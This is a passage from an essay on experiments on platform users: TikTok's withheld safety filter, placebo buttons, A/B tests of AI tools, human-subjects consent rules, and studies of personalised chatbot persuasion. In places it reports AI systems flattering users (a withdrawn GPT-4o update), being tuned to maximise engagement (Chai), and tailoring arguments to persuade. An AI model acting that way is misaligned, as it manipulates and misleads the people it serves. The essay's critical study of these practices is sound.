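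TikTok designed an experiment that left a random tenth of accounts unprotected by safety filters, including one boy's. The phrase "by design" is also easy to misread, and a heading in the senators' press release, *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children* (2026), reads as if the company had singled him out and disabled his filters. The senators call the inclusion of minors "presumably intentional", but TikTok may never have considered excluding them, which would be negligent rather than calculating but would not make the test any safer.

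Reports also differ on whether TikTok took the safeguard away from these users or never gave it to them. Carville writes that the company switched it off, while The Next Web describes users who stayed on the old version. The January date, some weeks after TikTok's announcement, fits either account. The difference matters a little because removing a protection someone already has is harder to defend than delaying it.

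### What is known about causation

The safeguard did not apply to the boy's account, and he saw thousands of dark videos. He would probably have seen fewer with the safeguard, since that was its purpose, but nobody outside TikTok knows how well it worked. Pixel Envy notes in TikTok's favor that users with the new version probably saw depressive videos too.

The document can't show whether the videos contributed to his death. It reviews only one account, so it can't show what would have happened to the same boy with a different feed, or how far he sought out such videos because he was already in distress. Blackburn told Bloomberg that the boy had been happy and had no mental health issues before that short period, which, if correct, makes an effect of the feed more plausible without proving it. His parents sued TikTok for wrongful death in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section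 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, without deciding whether the videos contributed to his death. An appeal is pending.

In May 2023, two months after its staff had finished the review, TikTok told Congress that it did not believe use of its platform had caused any user's suicide. The company may have sincerely believed this, but it did not mention the backtest, which was the most relevant information it had.

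Because TikTok assigned users at random, comparing the experiment's two groups would show whether people without the safeguard saw more videos about self-harm, searched for more of them or reported more distress. This would be much stronger evidence about the safeguard than one user's case, though it would not establish the cause of any particular death.

### TikTok's response

TikTok told Businessweek that the 2022 test was routine and that it had since refined its testing. A spokesperson expressed sympathy for bereaved families and pointed to the company's spending on safety. TikTok did not respond to Carville's request for comment on the senators' letter, which asked for answers to 13 questions by September 1. The questions included how many minors were in the group, whether TikTok had assessed the risk beforehand, and whether it was now running any such test on minors. According to The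 Next Web's *Two senators give TikTok until 1 September to explain its safety test*, such a letter carries no subpoena power, so the company was free to ignore it.

Businessweek made the document public on September 5, according to *Bloomberg* (2026), an article on the Greek news site Cretalive. The article's headline describes it as the secret document that TikTok did not want the two senators to see, which suggests but does not confirm that TikTok had refused to hand it over. Coverage of the case in October mentions no reply to the 13 questions.

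New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 and added the holdback test to her complaint in August 2026. TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests "may involve a portion of platform traffic that continued to receive the original experience" (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*), but denied that this made the platform less safe for those users. The denial is difficult to reconcile with the announcement of December 2021, because either the change protected people and users without it had less protection, or TikTok was advertising a safeguard that did nothing. TikTok's best answer would be that in early 2022 it did not yet know whether the change worked.

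### Placebo buttons

In the same complaint, New York makes an arguably worse allegation about Algo Refresh, a TikTok tool meant to reset a user's recommendations. The state alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users who turned on the tool, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). According to the state, these users believed they had reset their feeds, and TikTok compared them with users who got the working tool to see how the reset affected time on the site and advertising revenue.

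A product manager objected at the time, in an internal chat that the complaint quotes. "This feature is about algorithm transparency and control", the manager wrote. "A placebo group completely conflicts with that." TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. It said of the tests that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world. No court has ruled on the claims. TikTok settled a similar case with Alabama in September 2026, agreeing to pay up to $300 million and to change how the app works for teenagers there.

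A placebo helps isolate the effect of a reset button, because people who press the button differ from people who don't, and pressing it may itself change what they watch afterwards. TikTok therefore needed a comparison group who had also pressed the button. But it could have told some of these users "your feed will reset in seven days" and compared them with those whose feeds reset at once. This would have given a week of clean data without deceiving anyone, although some users might still have objected to the wait.

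Unlike the people in the holdback group, who had not asked for anything, those who pressed the button had noticed a problem with their feed and tried to fix it. If the allegation is true, the fake tool also discouraged them from trying something else, such as closing the app.

### When a company may hold back a safeguard

Withholding a safeguard from some users for the sake of a test can sometimes be justified, because companies often don't know whether a safeguard works. A filter that breaks up clusters of sad videos might also hide videos by people who have recovered from depression, which some viewers may find helpful. If TikTok had given the filter to everyone at once, it would have had much weaker evidence about whether the filter helped.

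Medical researchers face the same problem when they give some patients a placebo. They generally consider it acceptable while they don't know whether the treatment is better. Outsiders can't easily assess how uncertain TikTok was, but giving the filter to 90% of users suggests that the company expected it to help. Pixel Envy contrasts this with Google's practice of trying new features on a small group before expanding them. TikTok's rollout was nearly complete, and the company withheld the filter from the remaining 10% mostly to measure its effect.

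How many people that measurement needed is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of users who open the app on a given day, *n*h the size of the holdback group and *n*t the number of other users. The smallest difference in *p* that a one-day comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is about

*d* = 2.8 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*h + 1/*n*t)]

The table shows what holdback groups of different sizes could detect if TikTok had 150 million US users and 60% of them opened the app each day.

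| Users without the safeguard | Smallest detectable difference | The same, in daily users nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 0.04 percentage points | 56,000 |
| 1.5 million | 0.11 percentage points | 170,000 |
| 150,000 | 0.35 percentage points | 530,000 |

On these assumptions, a group of 150,000 would have been enough to reveal any large fall in use. The other 14.85 million people went without the safeguard so that TikTok could estimate its traffic more precisely. Rare outcomes, such as searches for methods of self-harm, require larger groups, so a study of safety could have justified more people than a study of engagement, but TikTok's staff gave engagement as the reason for the group. They also recommended under 1% for seven days, which amounts to an admission that the company could have managed with far fewer people.

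A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team, who worked there during the test but did not know about it, told Bloomberg that the control group was too large. He also thought TikTok should have excluded minors, and content such as suicide videos, from the test. TikTok did not address these points directly. The suggestion about content seems clearly right. The one about minors has a drawback, because a test on adults alone would not show whether the filter works for teenagers, whom it most needs to protect. TikTok could instead have given every teenager either a weaker or a stronger version of the filter and compared the two.

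The company could also have set a rule for removing people from the holdback group. The filter presumably had to detect harmful videos to break up clusters of them, so the company could have used the same software to monitor accounts in the group and turn the filter on for anyone whose feed passed some threshold. This would have shrunk the measured difference between the groups, because the worst-affected users would have left the old version. But learning slightly less about engagement is a small loss compared with the harm to a teenager who watches hundreds of videos a day about hopelessness.

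### Tests of AI products

AI companies have adopted the web industry's practice of testing different versions of a product on users, and some customers have begun to object. One dispute concerned Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. The tool has a plan mode, in which it writes a plan for the user to approve before it changes any code. In March 2026 a user complained publicly that Anthropic was testing different versions of this mode on customers without telling them. The user later softened the complaint and withdrew details, so it is weak evidence about what the versions contained or how much they differed.

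The grievance still makes sense. Programmers build habits and written instructions around a tool like this. If its plans suddenly get worse, they will probably suspect their instructions first and may spend an afternoon rewriting them. Someone who sees a slightly different News Feed loses nothing comparable. Professional users also pay for the tool and answer to employers or clients for the results.

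A month later, Anthropic tested which plan should include Claude Code. Willison (2026) reports in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* that on April 22 the company's pricing page dropped Claude Code from the $20-a-month Pro plan without an announcement, listing it only under the Max plans at $100 and $200. After an outcry online, Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, wrote that this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups and that existing subscribers were unaffected. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, did not believe the figure, because everyone he had talked to was seeing the new page. The old page was back within hours. Avasare said that updating the public page and documentation had been a mistake, and Willison wondered whether the test was still running out of public view.

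Anthropic did not say what it was measuring, but Willison guessed that it was trying to increase revenue. The people in the test were probably the least wronged, since they could see what the plan included before they paid, though they did not know that others were getting a better offer. Most of the harm was to people outside the test. Willison teaches journalists to use such tools, and he wrote that he would not base a course on one that cost $100 a month. He had also lost an hour trying to work out what was going on.

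OpenAI took the opportunity to promote its competing tool, Codex. Its engineering lead, Thibault Sottiaux, promised to keep Codex in the free and $20 plans and to "engage with the community well ahead" of important changes. A company could keep this commitment to announce important changes while running hundreds of smaller tests that it does not consider important.

OpenAI runs some tests openly. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers side by side and asks which is better, so the user knows they are being compared. Google was less open when it tested AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. In March 2024 it began showing them to a small share of US users who had not signed up to try them, because it wanted reactions from people other than enthusiasts. Despite this test, within days of the nationwide release that May, users were sharing absurd answers from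 the feature, including advice to put glue on pizza.

Smaller companies have gone further. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) reports A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users of Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters. Choosing replies likely to keep people talking lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. As with TikTok, the outcome was how much people used the product, which doesn't distinguish users who are lonely from users who are having fun.

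In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the mental health service Koko, announced that it had used the language model GPT-3 to help write messages of support to about 4,000 people. Recipients rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone. Morris said the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, and Koko withdrew the feature. Critics accused him of experimenting on people in distress without their consent. He replied that they had misunderstood and that the feature had been opt-in. Whatever recipients knew, this is one of the few cases in which disclosure seems to have removed the benefit. It did not do so in Denisova and Cairns's game experiments. It would be odd to treat this as a reason for secrecy, because people valued the messages in the belief that somebody had taken the trouble to write to them.

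### The companies' case, and its limits

Companies reply that they change their products constantly, and that untested changes also affect people. Rudder made this point in 2014, telling internet users that "you're the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time". Facebook's feed already left out most posts, using a formula that nobody had proved harmless. If Facebook had decided to show everyone fewer sad posts without running a study, the change would have affected far more people than the study did, and critics would have had no published paper to object to.

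This is a strong argument for testing. It would be perverse to forbid a company to test on 1% of its users a change that it may freely make for all of them, and such a rule would mainly leave companies knowing less about their own products. But the argument doesn't support everything that companies do in a test. It doesn't justify showing people false scores or fake buttons, which no company would introduce for all its users as an ordinary product change. It also doesn't justify running a test for a year when a week would be enough. And tests protect users only from harms that somebody measures. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, although the update's A/B test results had looked favorable.

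The choice of metric therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets. If TikTok had used the same random assignment to test whether its filter reduced exposure to videos about self-harm, and had planned to stop as soon as the answer was clear, fewer people would have objected, and with a weaker case, although the boy might still have been in the group.

When a company withholds a safeguard from some users to measure its effect on engagement, it is useful to ask what the company would do if the safeguard reduced engagement. If it would keep the safeguard anyway, the measurement can't change the decision, and it is hard to justify leaving millions of people unprotected to obtain it. The company might want to find a version that protects people equally well at less cost to its business. That is a legitimate aim, but the company can pursue it by comparing two versions of the safeguard,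 with nobody left on the old feed. If the company would remove the safeguard, users have good reason to want to know that before they are enrolled.

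## Consent and what people say about being tested

American rules on experiments depend mainly on who funds or regulates the work, and much less on what happens to the people in it. A university psychologist with a federal grant who wanted to hide cheerful posts from 155,000 people would have to get their consent first or persuade an ethics committee that consent was unnecessary, but Facebook did not have to do either.

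### Whom the Common Rule binds

The Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects, puts into practice the principles of the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. It normally requires researchers to get informed consent from each subject and approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs a study's risks against its expected benefits. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board needs at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution, and members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest.

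The rule covers an activity only if a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates it, and only if it is research involving human subjects. Research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Human subjects include people whose surroundings an investigator manipulates to study them.

The tutoring app's test of encouraging words clearly involves human subjects, but whether it is research is debatable. The company could say it isn't seeking generalizable knowledge if it only wants to know which version of its own app works better, but not if it planned a paper on encouragement and learning. The question rarely comes up, because no federal agency funds or regulates the app, and most company tests fall outside the rule for the same reason. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) gives the main exceptions as companies that make drugs,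 medical devices or biological products.

Universities can promise to follow the rule in all their research, whoever pays for it. Cornell, where some of the work on the Facebook paper was done, had made this promise. The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014) reports that Cornell narrowed it after critics complained about the university's role. The scandal therefore reduced the amount of research the rule covered.

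### When researchers may skip consent

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a review board may waive consent on five conditions. The research must involve no more than minimal risk. It must be impractical to do without the waiver. If it uses information that identifies people, it must also be impractical to do without the information in that form. The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must give subjects more information afterwards.

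With adult learners, the encouragement test would probably qualify for a waiver of consent. If the company asked permission, it could study only the people who agreed, and those who knew the purpose might work harder. The risk is trivial, and the company could tell everyone about the test afterward. If the Common Rule were extended to companies, they could therefore still run some A/B tests without consent forms, but someone outside the product team would have to decide that no form was needed.

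TikTok's holdback group is a harder case because it depends on what counts as minimal risk. The rule defines this as a risk no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. TikTok could have argued that users without its safeguard faced only the ordinary risk of using TikTok, since the app had worked that way for everyone until then. But the rule also requires boards to consider the risks that result from the research, as distinct from those people would face anyway. Without the test, these users would have had the safeguard, so a board should have counted its absence as a risk of the research. For teenagers who watch hundreds of videos a day, that risk would have been hard to call minimal.

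The rule also exempts some studies with "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have lasting effects. The subjects must be adults who agree beforehand, and researchers who want to deceive them must first get their consent to be misled. OkCupid's false match scores would not have met this condition, because its users had not agreed to be misled.

These exemptions may grow. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew-language article *Trump administration plans to ease oversight of human research*, reports that the US health department intends to exempt more low-risk studies and simplify approval of minor changes. As of October 2026 the plan had no full text, so it was unclear which studies it would exempt from review.

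### Do terms of service count as consent?

Companies often point out that users accepted their terms. The table compares what the Common Rule requires researchers to tell each subject with what typical terms and privacy policies provide.

| Required information | What users typically get |
|---|---|
| That this is research, with its purpose, duration and procedures | At most a line saying that the company does research or tests features |
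| Foreseeable risks | Nothing about the risks of a particular test |
| Expected benefits | A general promise to improve the product |
| Alternatives that might be better for the subject | None, apart from leaving |
| How far records stay confidential | A general account in the privacy policy |
| Compensation and treatment for injury, if the risk is more than minimal | Usually a limit on the company's liability |
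| Whom to contact about the research or an injury | A general support address |
| That people may refuse or stop without losing benefits | The reverse, since refusing the terms means losing the service |
| Whether others may reuse the data in later research | Sometimes a general statement |

Confidentiality is the only item that ordinary terms of service cover reasonably well. The rule also requires researchers to present the key information first, in understandable language, and to give people a chance to discuss it. It forbids wording that appears to waive a subject's legal rights, though waiving rights is a large part of the purpose of terms of service. A commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center likewise concluded that clicking "Agree" to blanket terms did not meet the requirements in Facebook's case.

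Better-drafted terms would solve some of these problems. A company could add a contact address and let users refuse tests while keeping their accounts. But it can't describe the purpose and risks of a test that nobody has designed yet, and people may accept the terms years before a test begins.

The rule allows "broad consent" to unspecified future studies, but only for storing and reusing information or biological samples, not for experiments that change how someone is treated. Researchers must describe the types of study well enough for a reasonable person to expect them, and must warn participants that they may not be told about particular studies, including some they might have refused. A chatbot company could easily write such a warning, but it would sound alarming on a sign-up screen.

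### Grimmelmann's case for consent

In Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, the law professor James Grimmelmann argues that companies should follow much the same rules as universities. His argument, as AcaWiki's summary of the article presents it, rests on four premises:

1. Facebook and OkCupid manipulated people's surroundings to study their reactions, so they did research on human subjects.
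2. Such research calls for consent and independent review, partly because researchers have an interest in the results and may treat people unfairly or dishonestly.
3. These reasons apply to companies as well as universities.
4. Accepting terms of service is not informed consent, because users cannot opt out of the experiments.

The third premise is hard to dispute on moral grounds. A feed full of sad videos affects a depressed teenager in the same way whether a university or TikTok is running the study. Schroeder (2016) similarly argues against letting private companies set their own rules for research. The main objection is practical. President Clinton and a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments both favored extending the Common Rule to private research. But according to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*, the prevailing view was that this would be cumbersome and hard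 to enforce, especially since most of the studies would carry little risk. A company running a thousand tests could not bring each one to a committee meeting, but it could sort them by risk and send only the serious ones.

The first premise causes more trouble because it covers so much. MediaPost reported that Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Henry claimed Facebook and OkCupid had broken a 2002 Maryland law on consent to research. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* replied that this reading could make basic product changes illegal in all sorts of industries. Grimmelmann held that companies may experiment as long as they do so ethically, and he wrote in *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering* (2014) that consent and review "aren't just the right thing. They're the law." His position doesn't remove the difficulty, because a shop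 that tries two window displays and counts its customers is also manipulating people's surroundings to study their reactions.

The Common Rule covers only research designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. That criterion would exclude the shop, but it draws the line in the wrong place. It would include Facebook's published study, whose average effects were tiny, and arguably exclude TikTok's holdback group, which the company used for its own measurements. It would also give companies a reason not to publish.

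### Meyer's "A/B illusion"

Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar and bioethicist, responded in the same issue. She had already defended the Facebook study in *Nature*, in a piece written with five other ethicists and signed by 28 more. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015), she explains that managers, lawmakers and doctors constantly introduce new practices, and that for most of these nobody requires evidence of safety or could feasibly do so. They impose the practice on everyone without asking. If they instead assign people at random to one of two practices and compare the results, they still don't ask, but they find out which one works. Meyer calls it an illusion that the test is morally more suspicious than the untested rollout.

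If a rule required consent to test a change but not to make it untested, a cautious manager would choose a version by instinct and never learn whether the choice was a mistake.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Meyer discusses experiments on 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. In one field experiment, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2015) sent a simplified form to employees who were saving little or nothing, and on some forms they stated how many colleagues of the same age were saving. This information reduced saving among one group who had not joined the plan, though an employer might reasonably have expected it to encourage them. If the employer had sent the message to everyone without a test, it would have reduced some employees' retirement savings and probably never found out.

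The comparison is convincing when nobody knows which arm is better. It weakens when one arm is known, or strongly suspected, to be worse. Suppose a safety filter will either help each user by one unit or harm each user by one unit, and the company thinks it will help with probability *p*. Someone without the filter then loses, on average,

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1 = 2*p* − 1

At *p* = 0.5 the loss is zero, so people in both arms have equally good prospects. At *p* = 0.9 each person held back loses 0.8 units on average compared with an untested rollout. The test might still be worthwhile, since the filter has a one-in-ten chance of harming everybody. But the people held back now give up an expected benefit so that others can gain from the knowledge, which is when the case for asking them is strongest.

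In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015), Meyer limits her claim to low-risk tests of how a practice affects the people subject to it, though people sometimes state it more broadly. A test that withholds a safeguard from teenagers to measure daily use does not fit that description. Like the companies' defense of testing, her comparison with rollouts doesn't cover false scores or fake buttons.

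Bad rollouts are also easier to notice and resist than bad tests, although many rollouts go unnoticed too. If a company makes its chatbot ruder for everyone, users can compare their experiences, journalists can write about it, and the company may have to reverse the change. If it does so for a random 1%, those users will probably blame themselves or the question they asked.

Gleibs (2015), in *The importance of informed consent in social media research*, argues that large online experiments still need consent to protect people's privacy, autonomy and control. This argument applies even when both arms of an experiment are equally safe. But if autonomy is the concern, imposing an untested change on a billion people is at least as objectionable as experimenting on them without consent. The inconsistency Meyer describes can be resolved by asking less of tests or more of rollouts. There is a good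 case for asking more of rollouts when chatbots learn to flatter users or keep them talking.

### Do people object to tests?

To test whether the illusion exists, Meyer, Heck and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, published as *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist when they insert a catheter. Some participants read that he had it printed on the back of every doctor's badge, others that he put it on posters in every treatment room, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one of the two methods and would adopt whichever worked better. People often rated the test as less appropriate than either policy on its own.

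The effect was just as strong among people with a scientific education. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* reports that many people who read about a test complained that the director had not asked for consent, but fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy raised the point. This fits Meyer's account well. It is weaker evidence that people think a rollout needs no consent, because participants were explaining their ratings in their own words, and the word "experiment" may have brought consent to mind. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may also object to tests because they believe experts already know what works and don't need to test it. None of the explanations they examined accounted for the whole effect.

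Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) found instead, in the six studies of company policies reported in *Critical Condition*, that people did not dislike an experiment more than the worst policy it tested. Participants judged either a change in policy or an experiment that tested it. When people found all the policies acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they objected to the experiment somewhat less than to that policy.

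### How the questions could produce the clash

Mislavsky and colleagues also explained how Meyer's results could arise without any dislike of experiments. Suppose half the participants would rate the badges 5 out of 5 and the posters 3, and the other half would do the opposite. Each policy then averages 4. If everyone rates a test as low as the policy they like less, the test averages 3, a point below each policy's average, even though no one rates it below both policies. When each participant sees only one scenario, the averages cannot show whether this has happened.

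Researchers can avoid the averaging problem by asking each person about both policies and the experiment that compares them. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) did so in five studies with 1,955 people and found that many still disapproved of experiments while approving of both policies. *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,909 laypeople and 2,149 clinicians, using the strict measure of how far each person rated the test below their own lowest-rated policy. Among laypeople, the gap was about a quarter to a half of a standard deviation for tests of catheter checklists and blood pressure drugs. Averaging therefore can't fully explain the disapproval of experiments.

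These designs have their own weakness, because someone who sees the three options side by side may regard the test as the choice of an indecisive director, which would not occur to patients who hear only about the test. Most of these authors also worked on the 2019 paper and reused some of its scenarios. Other teams have found less aversion, including Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. Dur, Non and colleagues found strong support for policy experiments in a representative survey of Dutch voters, reported in *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, especially among people without a firm opinion on the policy.

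Some people probably do dislike tests as such, particularly in medicine, where they expect a doctor to know what is best for them. There is less evidence of this for ordinary company products, where people's opinion of the worst version being tested better predicts their reaction to the test. This would explain why LinkedIn's tests drew less anger than Facebook's, since few people would object to a site that suggests distant acquaintances, but many would object to one that hides their friends' good news. None of the studies covered AI assistants that adapt without telling users. Someone who relies on a chatbot for advice on medication may think of it more as a doctor than as a website.

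Surveys about hypothetical cases also miss part of what upset people about the Facebook study. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2020) analyzed public comments on news articles about the study. Some commenters objected to being experimented on without having agreed to it. Others worried about what else a company with this power might do, such as influence politics. Another group thought the study was no big deal, or mocked anyone who had expected better from Facebook. People who comment on news sites aren't a fair sample of users, so the analysis can't be used to estimate how common each view was. But it shows that a consent form for one study would have satisfied only some of the critics, because others feared Facebook's power over the feed, which would continue after the study ended.

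### Which inferences users accept

An assistant that adapts to a person first has to infer something about them, and people's reactions to such inferences depend on more than whether they agreed to share their messages. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to export their conversation histories. A research tool used the histories to infer things such as each user's personality, relationships and goals. The participants then rated 215 of these inferences. They had picked about half of them themselves, and the tool had chosen the rest because they seemed especially sensitive.

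The participants were mostly curious. Their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Average comfort was 3.17 for inferences that people found intrusive but not surprising, and 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. This suggests that telling people early what a system infers could reduce their discomfort, although some of the surprising inferences may have been worse in other ways.

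Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate, but they saw no good reason for the system to know 23 of these. One participant had accepted that ChatGPT would help with her work but did not want it to remember anything about her family. Others objected when the tool treated a pasted job description or class assignment as a fact about them.

People were fairly comfortable with the AI company using an inference to improve later conversations (3.75 on average), and much less so with advertisers (2.58) or outside tools that act on the user's behalf (2.34) using one. But one participant found advertisements "not as personally intrusive if you're not changing how it talks to you", and said it gets creepy when the system changes how it talks. The survey question about improving conversations did not distinguish a more useful answer from a change in tone that the user never notices, so the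 3.75 doesn't show that people approve of hidden adaptation. The figures are also exploratory, since there were only 18 participants, mostly young and familiar with AI. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT may draw different ones.

Users can't easily foresee such inferences, so they would find it hard to give informed consent to them in advance. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play a person seeking support, based on a real profile from a US health survey, and talk to another model that played a chatbot. They instructed the first model to keep personal details private by default. A third model then read the conversation and guessed at 21 attributes, such as age, education and severity of depression. It recovered 33% to 41% of each profile, and 239 of the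 240 conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. Simulated patients may reveal more or less than real ones, but someone who agrees to "share this chat" is probably agreeing to share much more than they realize.

### What could replace individual consent

If companies can't ask every user about every test, they can look for substitutes that serve some of the purposes of consent. Most of these substitutes were designed for studies with a beginning and an end, whereas an assistant that updates its user model after each message, or updates its rule for answering each night, adapts on an ongoing basis.

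An opt-in panel of users who sign up for tests comes closest to real consent, because the company can tell volunteers that it will sometimes mislead them and let them leave whenever they like. The agreement can also cover a period of time instead of a single test, so it can work for continuous adaptation if the company renews it regularly. But volunteers differ from typical users, which is why Google moved its test of AI Overviews beyond them. A panel of enthusiasts would be a poor way to learn how a chatbot affects lonely or anxious people.

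An opt-out keeps the sample closer to the whole population but protects only those who know about it. Monteiro and colleagues found that a single switch doesn't match what people want, since they might wish to correct one inference, keep another from advertisers and let a third expire. Opting out also doesn't shield users from adaptation based on other people's reactions. A pupil can stop the tutoring app from learning from her taps, but she will still get answers in the style that other pupils' taps favored. To avoid that, she would need a version that doesn't learn from anybody.

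Debriefing means telling people afterwards what was done to them. OkCupid did this when it sent users their correct scores. Debriefing works well for a short deception that the company can reverse, but it doesn't help someone who has already been seriously harmed. It fails almost completely for continuous adaptation, because the adaptation doesn't end. The company could send a monthly summary instead, but by then the user may have made decisions based on the adapted answers.

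Review boards are more promising than user consent because they do not depend on users agreeing at a particular moment. Grimmelmann proposed that social media companies set up their own boards, partly so that they would know what experiments their employees were running. A traditional board approves a written plan and any later changes to it, but software that revises itself every night would make changes that nobody had submitted. The board would instead have to approve limits on which traits the system may infer, which outcome it may optimize and how far its behavior may drift, and decide what result would force it to stop. It would then need to check the running system against those limits more often than once a year, the minimum the Common Rule sets for riskier studies. It would also have to review tests in combination, since a test of tone and a test of memory might each be harmless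 alone but cause harm together. A board whose members all work for the company is a weak safeguard, and the one outside member required by the Common Rule would provide little independent oversight of a company with hundreds of millions of users.

A representative user panel would supply the view that such a board lacks. The company picks a random sample of users, explains a planned test in full and asks whether they would accept being in it without further notice. If most of them say no, the company cannot presume anyone's agreement. The dispute over A/B attitudes suggests that the wording of the question matters. Panel members may object to the word "experiment" itself, so the company should describe each arm and ask whether they would accept the worst one.

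Panels can meet again as a system changes and review samples of what it has recently told users. Their weakness is that adaptation affects people differently. If a chatbot behaves badly toward only one user in a thousand, a random panel of 500 has about a 61% chance of including none of those users. A company that wanted to know how its assistant treats people with eating disorders, for example, would have to recruit them deliberately and ask them about the behavior they get.

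## Adaptive persuasion

In adaptive persuasion, a system uses what it has learned about each person to change what they believe or buy, whereas a test of encouraging words changes how many exercises a pupil finishes.

### How it works

Suppose a chatbot's operator wants users to support a tax on sugary drinks. One user mentions that she has two children and runs a small shop. The chatbot opens with an argument about children's teeth because she is a parent. When she replies that the tax would hurt her sales, it switches to sales figures from a city that already has such a tax. If she then sounds annoyed, it may soften its tone. In each round, the chatbot infers something about her, picks an argument or tone to fit, and revises its user model based on her reply.

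Opening with the children's teeth is tailoring to the user's traits, which requires only a profile of her. Switching to the sales figures is adjusting during the conversation, based on how she reacts. Most experiments test only tailoring, by comparing a model given a list of someone's traits with the same model without the list. Both versions can respond to what the person writes, so the comparison doesn't measure any benefit from adjusting.

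### Tailoring to traits

The best-known result comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people take part in ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

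When GPT-4 had personal data about the person it was debating, the odds that the person would come to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such data. Leaving out ties, this means personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812). Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be due to chance.

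The 81.2% therefore combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. The data alone account for a factor of 1.812/1.219 = 1.487, an increase of 48.7%. The paper first reported this increase as significant (*P* = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error, which changed the *P* value to 0.07 (*Author Correction*, 2026). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, and they now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization helped. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still mistakenly attributed the whole 81.2% to personal data.

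A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalization made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. The researchers personalized the chatbots in three ways: putting the person's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, training the model on personalized conversations, and using a second model with personal data to select replies. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

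Other changes increased persuasion more than personalization did. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and telling it to provide facts and evidence added another 2.29. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Personalization added about a twentieth of the basic effect, though that could still be profitable for an advertiser who can reach millions of people at almost no cost.

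Other experiments have had mixed results. Argyle et al. (2025) found that messages written to fit a reader's traits and beliefs did little better than one generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments on charitable donations. Personalized appeals beat generic ones only in the second, and appeals personalized for the wrong sort of reader did worse than generic ones. If a system guesses people's traits from their messages, its wrong guesses may therefore reduce its persuasiveness more than its right guesses increase it.

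Tailoring can also weaken the argument. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* found that models sometimes drifted from a product's main purpose when they rewrote a recommendation to suit a personality type. When the researchers held the core content constant, messages matched to the reader's personality were more persuasive across several traits and topics.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues' interval is wide enough to include both no effect and a large one, while the British estimate is precise, small and positive. The studies also personalized different things, and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that this may explain some of the disagreement. Both main experiments used personal data from short surveys. A commercial assistant may have months of someone's private conversations, and the survey-based results are a poor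 guide to what it could do with them.

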